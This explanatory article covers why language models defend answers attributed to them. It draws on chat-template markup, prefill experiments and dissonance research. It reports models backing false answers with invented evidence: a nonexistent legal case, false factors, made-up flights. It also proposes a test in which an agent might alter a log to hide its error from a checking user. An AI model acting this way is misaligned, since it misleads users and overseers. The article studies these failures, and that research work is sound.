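# Why language models defend and rationalize answers attributed to them

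## How an answer comes to count as the model's own

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. After making a mistake, language models often support it, sometimes with made-up evidence. They may do the same for a mistake that somebody else wrote and attributed to them.

In 2023, a New York lawyer named Schwartz asked ChatGPT for decisions to support a client's claim against an airline. ChatGPT supplied several, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Schwartz later asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, and ChatGPT said it was and gave a citation, according to the transcript that Reason printed in *A Lawyer's Filing "Is Replete with Citations to Non-Existent Cases"* (2023). When Schwartz asked for the source, ChatGPT apologized for the earlier confusion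 and said that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case did exist and was in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. The case does not exist. According to the court's opinion in the client's case, *Mata v. Avianca*, the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* found no party by that name in electronic records going back to 2010, and the citation belongs to a different case. Neither database contains *Varghese*, so ChatGPT could not have found it by checking them.

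Later models have behaved similarly on much easier questions. In August 2025, Healy (2025) asked GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, how often the letter b appears in "blueberry". It answered three, defended that answer against objections, and elaborated on its reasons.

People also defend their mistakes, which psychologists have long attributed partly to a desire to be consistent with what they have said or done. Models may defend their answers for a similar reason, because they have some internal goal of agreeing with their earlier words. Or the defence may follow from the way they write, since each new word depends on the words already there. To test these explanations, researchers need to know what makes a piece of text the model's "own". This depends on how the text is labelled in the record of the conversation, which an outsider can change.

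### One token at a time

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words, called the *context*. The model gives each possible next word a probability, written p(next | context), where the upright bar means "given". In their example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then draws one word at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", that word is added to the context, and the model computes new probabilities for the word after "So long and thanks for all", giving "the" 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special marker that ends the response. The units the model predicts are more precisely called *tokens*, which are words or parts of words.

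The dependence of each new token on everything before it is *conditioning*. For a reply of three tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ to a prompt c, the probability of the whole reply is

p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × p(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂).

Both later factors are conditioned on the first token, so if that token is a mistake, everything after it continues a text that contains the mistake. The program does not go back and erase tokens. The model can still correct itself, but only by writing the correction later in the text, and only if a correction is a likely continuation.

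Jurafsky and Martin's other example is the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a likely first word, and once it is in the context, "Darwin" is a likely second. If the model had sampled "Alfred" instead, "Russel Wallace" would be a more natural continuation than "Darwin", even though the same model would nearly always name Darwin if asked afresh. The context also doesn't record how probable each token was, so an answer sampled at a probability of 0.3 looks the same as one sampled at 0.99.

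A neural network produces the probabilities. It is a large web of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*, which developers set in two broad phases. In the first, *pretraining*, the network predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and the training procedure corrects its failures by adjusting the weights to make the right token more probable. Pretraining gives the model its command of language and most of its knowledge, but does not make it a good assistant. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced another request of the same kind.

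*Post-training* turns this predictor into a model that answers requests. Developers train the network on instructions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses where people or other models preferred one, and then on problems whose answers a program can check. This phase makes some kinds of reply more likely than others, so it can also affect how readily a model admits an error or gives in when a user objects.

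### The markup that assigns the turns

A chat window shows two speakers, but the network receives a single sequence of tokens. A *chat template* defines how the conversation is converted, as explained in *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them. The software starts with a list of messages, each with a role: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for the developer's instructions, which usually come first. It joins them into one sequence and inserts special tokens that show where messages begin and end. The format varies between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct has markers around the user's messages, and any text outside them is the assistant's, while Zephyr-7B, made from the same base model, has a label for each speaker.

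During post-training, the model learns to write the kind of text that follows the assistant marker. Hugging Face warns that if the software leaves off the final assistant marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

These markers are the only explicit sign of authorship in the sequence, so an experimenter can put the same sentence, such as "Blueberry has three b's", in either the user's turn or the assistant's. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use this to test whether a model treats the same text differently when it appears in an assistant, user or system message and only the markup changes. They point out that the text in the assistant's role need not have come from the model, because a model in ordinary use has only its context as a record of what it wrote.

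An *authorship effect* is a difference in how a model treats the same text when the markup presents it as the model's own. This difference does not by itself show that the model is attached to its own words, because moving a claim between the user's turn and the assistant's also changes what kind of reply would be normal. A user's claim invites comment, whereas an assistant usually builds on its own earlier statements.

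The same dependence on the record explains why a model has no memory of an earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface through which programmers send requests to Claude models keeps nothing between requests by default. The programmer's software resends the whole conversation each time, including Claude's previous replies, which "don't have to come from Claude". A newer option stores the conversation on Anthropic's side for a few minutes, which saves resending it. As Jurafsky and Martin note, the conversation doesn't change the model's weights, and whatever the model picked up from the context is lost when the conversation ends. Chatbots that seem to remember last week's chat generally do so because the software copies notes or excerpts from it into the new context.

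Researchers can test language models in a way that psychologists cannot test people. They can let a model defend a claim, then open a fresh conversation with the same model and ask whether the claim is true, without showing it the earlier answer. If the model now rejects the claim, ignorance cannot fully explain why it defended it. One such reversal proves little, because tokens are sampled partly at random and the same question can get different answers on different runs, so the rate of reversals over many questions is more informative.

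### Text the model did not write

*Prefill* is text that someone else writes and places in the assistant's turn as if the model had produced it. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for an assistant message at the end of the request that Claude then continues. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for the Latin for "ant" and offers three options. The programmer starts the reply with "The answer is (" and Claude adds the correct letter, C. Prefill is useful for controlling the format of an answer, but the programmer could just as easily type the wrong letter after the bracket and leave the model to continue from there.

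A prefill, as Anthropic uses the term, stops partway through a message, and the model has to continue from there. An experimenter can also write a complete wrong answer into an earlier assistant turn and follow it with a new question from the user, which gives the model more opportunity to reconsider the answer. The choice between these methods is partly practical. Anthropic's interface accepts unfinished final messages only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models. It returns an error for newer ones, though it still accepts invented earlier turns. Anyone can run open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, without this restriction, and Hugging Face's software has a setting that removes the end marker from the last message so that the model continues it.

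Researchers describe the origin of a text with two terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A *policy* is the rule by which the system picks its next action, which for a language model is the next token. *On-policy* text is text that the model under test generated, and *off-policy* text is text that came from another model, a person or the experimenter. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses conversations in which text from another source replaces one of the assistant's turns. Off-policy text is also common outside the laboratory. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gives agents as an example, meaning models that operate other programs and act on the results. Their contexts mix the model's own output with large amounts of tool output, retrieved documents and files.

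A model cannot distinguish an answer it wrote from one an experimenter inserted if both contain exactly the same tokens in the same order, because the network performs the same calculations either way. Usually, though, the inserted text differs from what the model would have written. At every position the network has already computed which tokens were likely to come next, and text from another source repeatedly contains unlikely ones. *From Simulation to Enaction* suggests that a model may compare stored traces of what it was about to write with what actually arrived. A prefilled answer can therefore carry the assistant's label and still show signs that it came from elsewhere.

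An experiment with planted errors can't replace one with errors the model made itself. A model's own errors cluster on questions where it is weak or misled, while an experimenter can plant an error on a question the model reliably answers correctly. If the model then drops the planted error, it may have detected that the error was not its own, or it may have dropped it only because it could answer the question correctly.

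### Hidden reasoning and internal activity

Many current systems are *reasoning models*, which post-training has taught to write out intermediate steps before the answer. These steps are ordinary tokens, and the answer is conditioned on them, but the user often does not see them. Anthropic's interface leaves the field for them empty unless the programmer asks for a summary. In one of the company's examples, a single-letter reply counts as 32 output tokens, most of them hidden.

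Hidden reasoning gives a model a chance to catch a mistake before it writes the answer, but prefilling can remove that chance. According to Hugging Face, if an experimenter fills in the start of the visible answer, the template closes the reasoning section before the model has written anything. In the Claude models that accept a prefill, reasoning is off whenever one is used. A reasoning model that goes along with a prefilled error may therefore have had no opportunity to reason first. An experimenter who wants to keep the reasoning can put the error in an earlier turn, or start the reasoning section and leave it open.

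All of this concerns text going in and text coming out. Researchers with access to the weights can also look at what happens in between. As the network processes each token, its successive layers turn it into long lists of numbers, or *activations*, which represent the token in its context. To "read" the activations is to find a pattern in them that goes along with some property of the text, such as whose turn it belongs to. Li and colleagues give a simple formula for that case. The activations h for a token in a message are roughly

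h ≈ c + u + ε if the message is the assistant's, and h ≈ c + ε if it is not,

where c stands for the content and the computation under way, u is a mark that says "own message", and ε is everything else. A later step in the network can be sensitive to u, in which case the model's behaviour may depend on who wrote the message. It can also ignore u, and then the output is the same whoever wrote it. So a model might register that a text is its own and make no use of the fact when it judges whether the text is right.

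Reading the activations cannot settle whether a pattern matters, because a pattern may accompany a behaviour without causing it. To test whether it has an effect, researchers can change the activations. In *activation steering*, they add a chosen pattern while the model is running and watch how the output changes. Li and colleagues use a related edit that exchanges the mark. They give the assistant's message the values that the same words have in a user's message, or the reverse, and leave the words and the markup unchanged. If such an edit changes how a model treats an answer, the mark partly determines that treatment.

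## Human consistency motives and the rival explanations for models

If swapping the internal mark that means "own message" changes how a model treats an answer, then authorship affects the model's behaviour, but the result would not explain why. One candidate explanation comes from human psychology. People who have said something they did not believe sometimes come to believe it, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether a drive towards consistency is the cause. Researchers now adapt these psychology experiments for language models, so the strengths and weaknesses of the human evidence carry over to the model studies.

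### Dissonance as a drive

The American psychologist Leon Festinger published his theory of *cognitive dissonance* in 1957. In this theory, a cognition is anything a person knows or believes, including about their own behaviour. Two cognitions are dissonant if they do not fit together psychologically, as when a man finds a job dull but knows he has just told somebody that it is fun. Dissonance is uncomfortable, and people act to reduce it. In his *Scientific American* article *Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger wrote that dissonance drives a person to change an opinion or a way of behaving, much as hunger drives a person to eat.

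A hungry person may cook, go to a restaurant or borrow food from a neighbour, and will try another option if one fails. People should be similarly flexible in how they reduce dissonance. The man could decide that the job is quite interesting after all, that he had a good reason to lie, or that the lie was trivial.

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, give a rough formula for the strength of the drive. Take everything that conflicts with what the man said and call the total D. Take everything that fits with his having said it, such as a payment or a threat, and call that total C. The magnitude of dissonance then depends on

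D / (D + C).

Suppose that his real opinion of the job counts for 4 and a small payment counts for 1. The ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. If the payment instead counts for 12, the ratio falls to 4/16, or 0.25. These numbers are invented, because there is no way to measure the weight of a cognition, but they show the direction of the prediction. A large payment gives the man a sufficient reason for the lie, so he has little need to change his mind. Dissonance should be greatest when the payment is only just enough to get him to lie.

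To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith gave Stanford students two deliberately tedious tasks. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with spools and emptying it, then half an hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then falsely told some of them that the study was about expectations, and that an assistant who usually told the next participant how enjoyable the tasks were hadn't turned up. He offered some of these students $1 to stand in and others $20. They then praised the tasks to a young woman who was secretly working for the experimenters. A control group did the tasks but didn't describe them to another participant.

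Afterwards, an interviewer who appeared to be conducting an unrelated survey for the psychology department asked each student to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting). The control group averaged −0.45. Students paid $20 gave nearly the same rating, averaging −0.05, while students paid $1 averaged +1.35. If the amount paid had made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the two paid groups would have arisen by chance about 3% of the time.

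An earlier theory held that people who improvise a speech talk themselves into its conclusion by thinking up arguments for it. This could explain the ratings if the students paid $1 had tried harder. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who did not know what each student was paid scored them for content and persuasiveness. The $20 students scored slightly higher. The interviewer had also asked whether the experiment was scientifically important, since a student could reduce dissonance by deciding that the lie had served a worthy purpose. The $1 group also gave the highest ratings on this question, though the evidence was weaker. The groups hardly differed on how much they said they had learned, a question that offered no way to reduce dissonance.

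Each group had only 20 students after Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the results of seven from the $1 condition and four from the $20 condition. Some of these students had grown suspicious, some had refused the money, and two in the $1 condition had told the woman that the tasks were boring. Students who dislike a task enough to say so are presumably the least likely to decide that they enjoyed it, so leaving them out may have raised the $1 group's average.

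### The same results without a motive

In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed an explanation for such results that did not involve a drive. According to his *self-perception theory*, people often have only weak or ambiguous inner evidence of what they think, so they infer their attitudes as an outsider would, from their actions and the circumstances. Someone who hears a student praise a task for $20 will suspect that the student said it for the money, but if the payment was only $1, the listener may conclude that the task had some merit. Bem suggested that the students reasoned about themselves in the same way, without feeling discomfort.

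Bem's theory implies that observers should be able to guess the results. Calder, Ross and Insko (1973), in *Attitude Change and Attitude Attribution*, paired each participant with an observer, who watched the participant do a dull task and then behave insincerely about it. Among participants who had a choice about the insincere act, lower pay went with greater enjoyment, as Festinger's theory predicts. When the act was compulsory, better pay went with greater enjoyment. The observers' estimates of the participants' enjoyment followed both patterns closely, but they did not fully match Bem's theory, because the observers attributed the least enjoyment to people who had chosen to be insincere.

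This is perhaps the most useful human experiment of the period for understanding language models. An observer who predicts what a person will say next from what that person has said and done is doing something close to what a language model does with a transcript. If such predictions reproduce the effects of dissonance, a good enough predictor of human text should reproduce them too, whether or not it has any drive of its own.

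Experiments that measure only attitudes may be unable to separate Bem's theory from Festinger's. Greenwald (1975), in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*, examined two experiments that had tried. In both, researchers reminded some participants of their original opinion. They assumed that a reminder should increase attitude change if Festinger was right, because it would sharpen the conflict, and reduce it if Bem was right, because it would supply the missing inner evidence. One experiment favoured Bem and the other Festinger. Greenwald showed that either theory could have predicted the opposite effect. Under Festinger's theory, a reminder might commit people to their old opinion, making it easier to reduce dissonance in some way other than changing that opinion. For Bem's theory, Greenwald imagines a priest, known for opposing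 abortion, who carries a placard in favour of it. An observer who knows the priest's history may infer an especially strong conversion.

Greenwald thought dissonance theory might be easier to refute by testing its predictions about the body, because it posits a state of arousal and Bem's theory does not. Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *Dissonance and the Pill*, had already tested for arousal indirectly. They gave 77 male first-year students a pill, supposedly for a separate experiment. They told one group that it would make them tense, another that it would relax them, and a third that it would have no side effects. The students then wrote an essay against their own opinions, some with a free choice about writing it and others with little.

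Among students who expected no side effects from the pill, those who could choose whether to write the essay moved further towards its position than those who could not. This is the usual dissonance effect, since a person who could have refused has no outside excuse. The effect almost disappeared among students who expected the pill to make them tense. Their essays were still inconsistent with their views, but they could blame the pill for any discomfort, and so apparently had no reason to relieve it by changing their minds. The effect grew among those who expected to feel relaxed. The essay and the choice were the same in each group, so if students had inferred their attitudes from their behaviour alone, the results should have been the same too.

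Later experiments also linked attitude change to arousal. In a 1978 study by Cooper, Zanna and Taves, students who took a real sedative changed their attitudes little, and a stimulant increased the change. Croyle and Cooper (1983) measured the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, and found signs of arousal after people had freely argued against their own views.

### What survived replication

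In this general method, which psychologists call *induced compliance*, the experimenter gets people to act against their attitudes and then measures the attitudes. Most researchers eventually stopped varying the payment and instead varied how free people were to refuse. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this version in 39 laboratories in 19 countries and recruited 4,898 students. They based it on an experiment by Croyle and Cooper that had ten people in each condition, and they fixed their design and analysis before collecting data.

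In most laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees. The experimenter reminded one group that this was voluntary and simply told the other to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. All three groups then rated their agreement with raising fees from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

The students with a choice felt freer to decline than those without one, averaging 6.50 against 4.44 on a nine-point scale, but their attitudes did not differ detectably, averaging 2.60 with a choice and 2.66 without. The standardized difference in attitudes, *d*, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was −0.03. It had been 2.40 in Croyle and Cooper's experiment and 0.81 in an analysis that pooled published experiments of this type.

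Writing the arguments did have an effect. Students who wrote about other policies averaged 2.14, a difference of d = 0.26 from the students who had freely argued for higher fees. Students who argued against their own views, whether by choice or not, also reported more discomfort and much more inner conflict. This looks like dissonance that doesn't require choice, but among students who had chosen to write for higher fees, the more uncomfortable ones supported the increase less. If discomfort drove the change in attitude, we would expect them to support it more, although students who had already changed their minds may have remembered less discomfort. As Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge, the students may also have persuaded themselves with their own arguments, which doesn't require discomfort.

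Critics objected that the comparison could not work because the students without a choice had felt too free, with an average rating close to the middle of the scale. In their reply, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) found nine earlier studies in which the corresponding group had felt even freer, but the researchers still interpreted the results as support for the theory. They also reviewed 104 studies that used the essay method. These had an average of about 17 people per condition, while detecting a typical effect in social psychology takes 86, and none of the earlier studies had registered its plan in advance. Sleegers and colleagues do not think they have disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one method.

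The replication did not repeat the payment experiment or the pill experiment. But the pill was supposed to remove the effect of choice, so if choice has no reliable effect, the most direct evidence that discomfort drives attitude change is also in doubt. The pill experiment was also small, with ten people per condition according to Sleegers and colleagues. The finding that people shift slightly towards a position after arguing for it remains fairly secure.

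This complicates any claim that a model behaves "like a human". If a model's attitudes shifted much more after an essay it chose to write than after an assigned one, it would fit the textbook account of human behavior better than it fit the students in the 39 laboratories. Models learn from text that includes those textbooks, so a large effect of choice might show only that the model has learned how such accounts usually go.

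### Narrowing "only conditioning"

A common objection to all comparisons of this kind is that the results are "context window effects", meaning effects of the text already in the context. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) recount in *Reply to Cummins et al.* that critics explained their results on essays by OpenAI's GPT-4o this way. Everything a model writes depends on its context, so the objection explains very little. A model would write through p(next | context) whether or not it had a strong drive to agree with its past words. Similarly, describing human behavior as "only neurons firing" does not help decide between Festinger's and Bem's explanations of it.

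The phrase is informative when it specifies which features of the context affect the model's behavior and how. At least three hypotheses are worth separating.

According to the *content hypothesis*, earlier text influences a model equally whoever wrote it. Most documents are internally consistent. Someone who writes on a web page that "blueberry" has three b's is more likely to go on to explain where they are than to deny it, and a network that has learned to continue such pages will tend to do the same. A false claim should therefore make further false claims equally likely whether it appears in the user's turn, a retrieved document or the model's own turn. The nearest human counterpart is self-persuasion, in which people are persuaded by the arguments they produce, largely regardless of why they produced them.

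The *role hypothesis* adds authorship to the explanation. People in written dialogue usually stand by what they have said, and assistants in post-training examples usually build on their earlier replies. A model may have learned this pattern and so treat a claim differently when it is labeled as the assistant's, without doing so to serve a goal. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues more generally that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, meaning that the network produces what such a character would be likely to say, given the conversation so far.

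"Role play with large language models" gives the example of a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object. It need not have chosen one. Each answer fits the earlier ones, and at the end the chatbot names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. It is consistent throughout the game, yet it has no hidden object in mind and need not have a motive to be consistent. Bem's theory is easy to restate in these terms. The network infers from the transcript what the speaker thinks, then writes the speaker's next line to match.

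The *motive hypothesis* is that the model has a goal of making its present words agree with its past words. A functional account of desire, which defines a desire by what it does, can explain what this means without assuming anything about experience. In Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984), to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A chess program arguably desires to win in this sense, even if it doesn't mind losing, because it chooses the moves its calculations favour and changes its plan when the opponent blocks it.

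Neither the role hypothesis nor the motive hypothesis requires the model to feel anything. A novelist can write an angry character's next line without being angry, and a functional motive consists of dispositions to act. Festinger's theory does involve feeling, because it says that people are trying to reduce discomfort. A model could therefore have a consistency motive without having cognitive dissonance in Festinger's sense, and finding no signs of discomfort in a model would not refute the motive hypothesis.

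### Predictions that could tell the hypotheses apart

Greenwald's criticism applies to these hypotheses too. Each could explain almost any single result after the fact, so the predictions need to be tied to particular procedures beforehand. The table gives the simplest version of each.

| What the experimenter varies or measures | Content hypothesis | Role hypothesis | Motive hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
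| The same text under a different author | Equal support | More support for its own text | More support for its own text |
| A chosen or an assigned act | No difference if the resulting text is the same | A difference where people would expect one | More support after a chosen act, if the motive is like Festinger's |
| Knowledge elsewhere | Intact in a new conversation; errors spread to related topics in the old one | Intact in a new conversation; errors appear where the speaker's word is at stake | Intact in a new conversation; may give way in the old one |
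| Another way to remove the inconsistency | As much defence as before, or more | Less defence where a speaker would normally accept the excuse | Less defence, whatever the way |
| Different means to the same end | More text that agrees | Familiar ways of standing by one's word | Unfamiliar means when the familiar ones fail |
| A cost for persisting | No special willingness to pay | As much persistence as suits the character | Some cost accepted for the sake of agreement |

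Changing the attributed author is the best test of the content hypothesis, but it can't distinguish between the other two, because both predict an authorship effect. A fair comparison keeps the claim in the same turn and changes only the attribution, for example by presenting the same earlier answer as this assistant's or another assistant's. Li and colleagues make an even cleaner comparison by swapping internal marks.

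To compare chosen and assigned acts, an experimenter can let a model choose between two essay topics or assign it one, then prefill the same essay in both cases. The content hypothesis predicts no difference between the cases, since the arguments are the same. The role hypothesis predicts a difference to the extent that written accounts of people contain one. The later form of Festinger's theory also predicts a difference. A simpler motive to agree with everything one has said would produce none. Given the results from the 39 laboratories, this experiment is a poor test of whether a model has a motive, whatever the result.

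All three hypotheses predict that a model will still know the right answer in a new conversation, so asking it there cannot distinguish between them. A better test looks for the knowledge within the original conversation. Festinger and Carlsmith did something similar when they had a seemingly unconnected interviewer ask for the students' opinions, so that the students would not feel bound to keep up the lie. In the blueberry example, an experimenter could ask the model to write a program that depends on the correct count, without mentioning the earlier answer. If the program is correct but the model still insists on three b's when the user raises the question, the error appears only where the speaker would have to back down. That result would favour the role hypothesis over a motive that works by changing beliefs, but it would not rule out a motive merely to appear consistent.

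A better test of motive gives the model another way to remove the inconsistency without indicating whether its answer was right. An experimenter who blames the answer on a software fault also hints that it was wrong, so a model that then drops the answer may only be responding to the hint. Suppose instead that the model can first say that the question was ambiguous and its answer was reasonable on one reading. If it has a goal of agreeing with its past words, this excuse partly achieves that goal, so the model should then defend the answer less. The content hypothesis suggests the opposite, because the excuse adds text that supports the answer. The role hypothesis makes no firm prediction until someone specifies how speakers behave after making excuses. The pill experiment is a less suitable pattern for such tests than it may seem, because it worked by offering another explanation for a feeling,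 and a purely functional motive need not involve feelings.

If a consistency motive works like hunger, a model should pursue consistency by whatever means are available. Models already defend answers in several ways, such as inventing sources, redefining terms and adding exceptions, but human writing contains many examples of each, so the role hypothesis easily explains the variety. A harder test would use an agent with access to files. Suppose its earlier answer is in a log that a user is about to check, and the usual verbal defences are unavailable. The agent could alter the log. The experiment would need two comparisons, one in which the same answer belongs to another agent and one in which altering the log would not make the answer look right. If the agent altered the log only when doing so protected its own consistency, and switched to another method when the log was locked, the motive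 hypothesis would explain its behaviour much better than a habit of speech would.

Penalties for consistency help for a similar reason. Barry Staw found in 1976 that people sometimes put more money into a failing investment that they chose themselves, and a model could show the same pattern because it has read about people who do. A model with a motive to be consistent should also give up some of its task score, its computing budget or the user's approval to avoid contradicting itself, and stop when it would lose too much. For this evidence to be persuasive, the experimenter has to show that the model understands the penalty and that contradicting itself would avoid it. Otherwise the model may persist because it still thinks its answer is right.

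Even a full set of such results might not rule out the role hypothesis. People try to be consistent, and a model that plays a person convincingly may play this trait too, including the flexibility in how they stay consistent and the willingness to give something up for it. While it does so, it will meet much of the functional definition of a motive. Shanahan and colleagues make a parallel point about self-preservation. A chatbot that only plays a character who wants to survive could still do real harm if it could act on what the character would do. Experimenters can partly separate the model's own tendencies from the character's by changing the character. If a model defends its answers as a proud expert but drops them readily as a novice who enjoys being corrected, the tendency belongs to the character. If the tendency persisted across such different characters, including some with no reason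 to care about consistency, that would be stronger evidence that it belongs to the model.

Greenwald hoped that physiological measures might distinguish between rival explanations where attitude ratings could not, and a model's activations offer similar evidence. Finding a pattern that appears whenever a model contradicts itself would not be enough, but researchers could use activation steering to test the pattern's effects. If suppressing one pattern reduced invented sources, excuses and altered logs together, without making the model worse at noticing contradictions in other people's text, that would suggest that these defences have a common cause, as the motive hypothesis requires. If each kind of defence depended on a separate pattern, a collection of learned habits would be the more likely explanation.

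## False explanations for a wrong first answer

In 2023, researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 said it is not and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked in a separate session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 said it is not.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024) describes *hallucination snowballing*, in which a model states a plausible falsehood (a hallucination) and then supports it with further false claims that it can recognize as false when they are presented separately. This behaviour is weaker evidence of a motive to be consistent than it appears, because ordinary conditioning on the earlier text could also produce it.

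### Three sets of questions

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and it always was. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. Each question in the third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether any series of them led from one city to another, and none did. A model that answers wrongly therefore has to support its answer with something false and easy to check, such as a pair of factors, a named senator or a flight that isn't on the list.

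The researchers ran the questions on ChatGPT and GPT-4 in spring 2023 and later added Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. ChatGPT answered 60% of the questions wrongly and GPT-4 83%, and every wrong answer came with a justification. They then took the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. On average across the three sets of questions, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false claims as false, GPT-4 87% and Llama 2 94%. ChatGPT rejected nearly all the flights it had invented, but only 37% of its false factors.

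In one flight question, GPT-4 supported a wrong answer by inventing the one flight that would have made it true. Asked about a route from city F to city I, it said there was one and gave five flights: F to H, H to K, K to G, G to B and B to I. Four of these were on the list in the question. The invented flight, K to G, connected two networks that were otherwise separate.

The high error rates are weaker evidence about the models' abilities than they seem, because all the questions in a set have the same correct answer. Only about one in nine whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, so "no" is a good guess for a model that hasn't done the calculation, but it is wrong for every question in the set. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in March 2024, GPT-4 called 494 of the 500 primes non-prime.

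The recognition rates have a similar weakness, because the correct reply to a question about a false factor or an invented flight is always "no". A model that tends to say "no" would appear to know more than it does. Matching questions about true factors, such as whether 13 divides 9685, would have shown how much of the recognition came from knowledge. The senator questions are less open to this objection. In one example, GPT-4 correctly confirmed that John P. Hale had represented New Hampshire and denied that he had graduated from the University of Pennsylvania.

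### Why the first answer is wrong

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing under two conditions. The first is early commitment, in which the model answers before explaining. GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" for 95.67% of the questions, and ChatGPT's was for 98.40%. The second condition is that the question needs too many successive steps for the model to work out the answer before it writes its first token.

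The second condition follows from how these networks work. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current chatbots, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before producing the next token. Tracing a route through a flight network can take many steps, each of which depends on the one before. Theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal implies that a transformer cannot solve such problems while producing a single token once the problems are large enough, if some widely believed conjectures in computer science are true. Their work does not establish that a four-digit number or a list of 12 flights is large enough.

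Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing discourage models from saying when they cannot work out an answer. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty.

### From a slight lean to a confident argument

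The chain of probabilities from the first section splits naturally here into two parts:

p(reply | question) = p(answer | question) × p(explanation | question, answer).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model asked whether 9677 is prime gives the wrong answer, "No", with probability 0.55 and "Yes" with probability 0.45. After "No", it gives a false pair of factors with probability 0.90, a vague explanation with probability 0.08 and a retraction with probability 0.02. The model would therefore give a false factorization in 0.55 × 0.90, or about half, of its replies, and retract a wrong answer in 0.55 × 0.02, or about 1%.

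The model only slightly favours "No", but its explanation won't sound hesitant, because the context contains the word and not its probability. If the software always takes the most probable token, as in the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the reply will begin with "No" every time, even though no part of the calculation represents a goal. In a new conversation, the same model might give "Yes" a probability of only 0.05 when asked whether 13 divides 9677. This doesn't contradict the 0.90, because the two probabilities have different contexts.

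A slight lean towards the wrong answer is enough in principle to produce it, but the models apparently leaned strongly towards it on most of these questions. Zhang and colleagues also sampled tokens at random, with settings that gave less probable words more of a chance, and GPT-4's average error rate hardly changed, going from 83.4% to 81.7%. If most first answers had been close to a 55–45 split between wrong and right, the error rate should have moved towards 50%.

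Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why a false explanation is so likely to follow a wrong answer. The first is that writers usually delete their mistakes before they publish, so training text contains few examples of someone giving a wrong answer, noticing and starting again. The second is *exposure bias*. During pretraining, the network predicts each token from text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own output, including mistakes unlike those in its training text. Reinforcement learning can reduce this mismatch because it trains a model on its own output.

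They also tried beam search on Llama 2. This method keeps several candidate replies at once, so it might abandon one that began badly. With ten candidates, the model made fewer errors on primes and more on senators, and the overall error rate stayed the same.

The equation, like any account based on conditioning, is compatible with a motive, which would appear as a high probability of a supporting explanation. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that writing one word at a time explains little about hallucination, because people also speak one word at a time.

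### Reasoning before the answer

If early commitment causes the trouble, asking for the reasoning first should help. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, with these results:

| Wrong answers out of 500 | ChatGPT, direct | ChatGPT, step by step | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 339 | 2 | 374 | 37 |
| Senators | 153 | 0 | 435 | 0 |
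| Flights | 410 | 139 | 442 | 21 |

GPT-4 still made 58 errors, and 55 of them (about 95%) involved snowballing. That share stayed high, but the number of snowballed errors fell from 1,086 to 55. The remaining ones began inside the reasoning. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights out of city E when there were only two, then used the invented flight to continue the route.

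The instruction gave mixed results with Llama 2. When the researchers combined three problems into one question, for example by asking whether any of three numbers was not prime, ChatGPT and GPT-4 got more than half of the questions wrong even with the instruction. In over 65% of those wrong answers the error snowballed, often because the model again answered part of the question before working it out.

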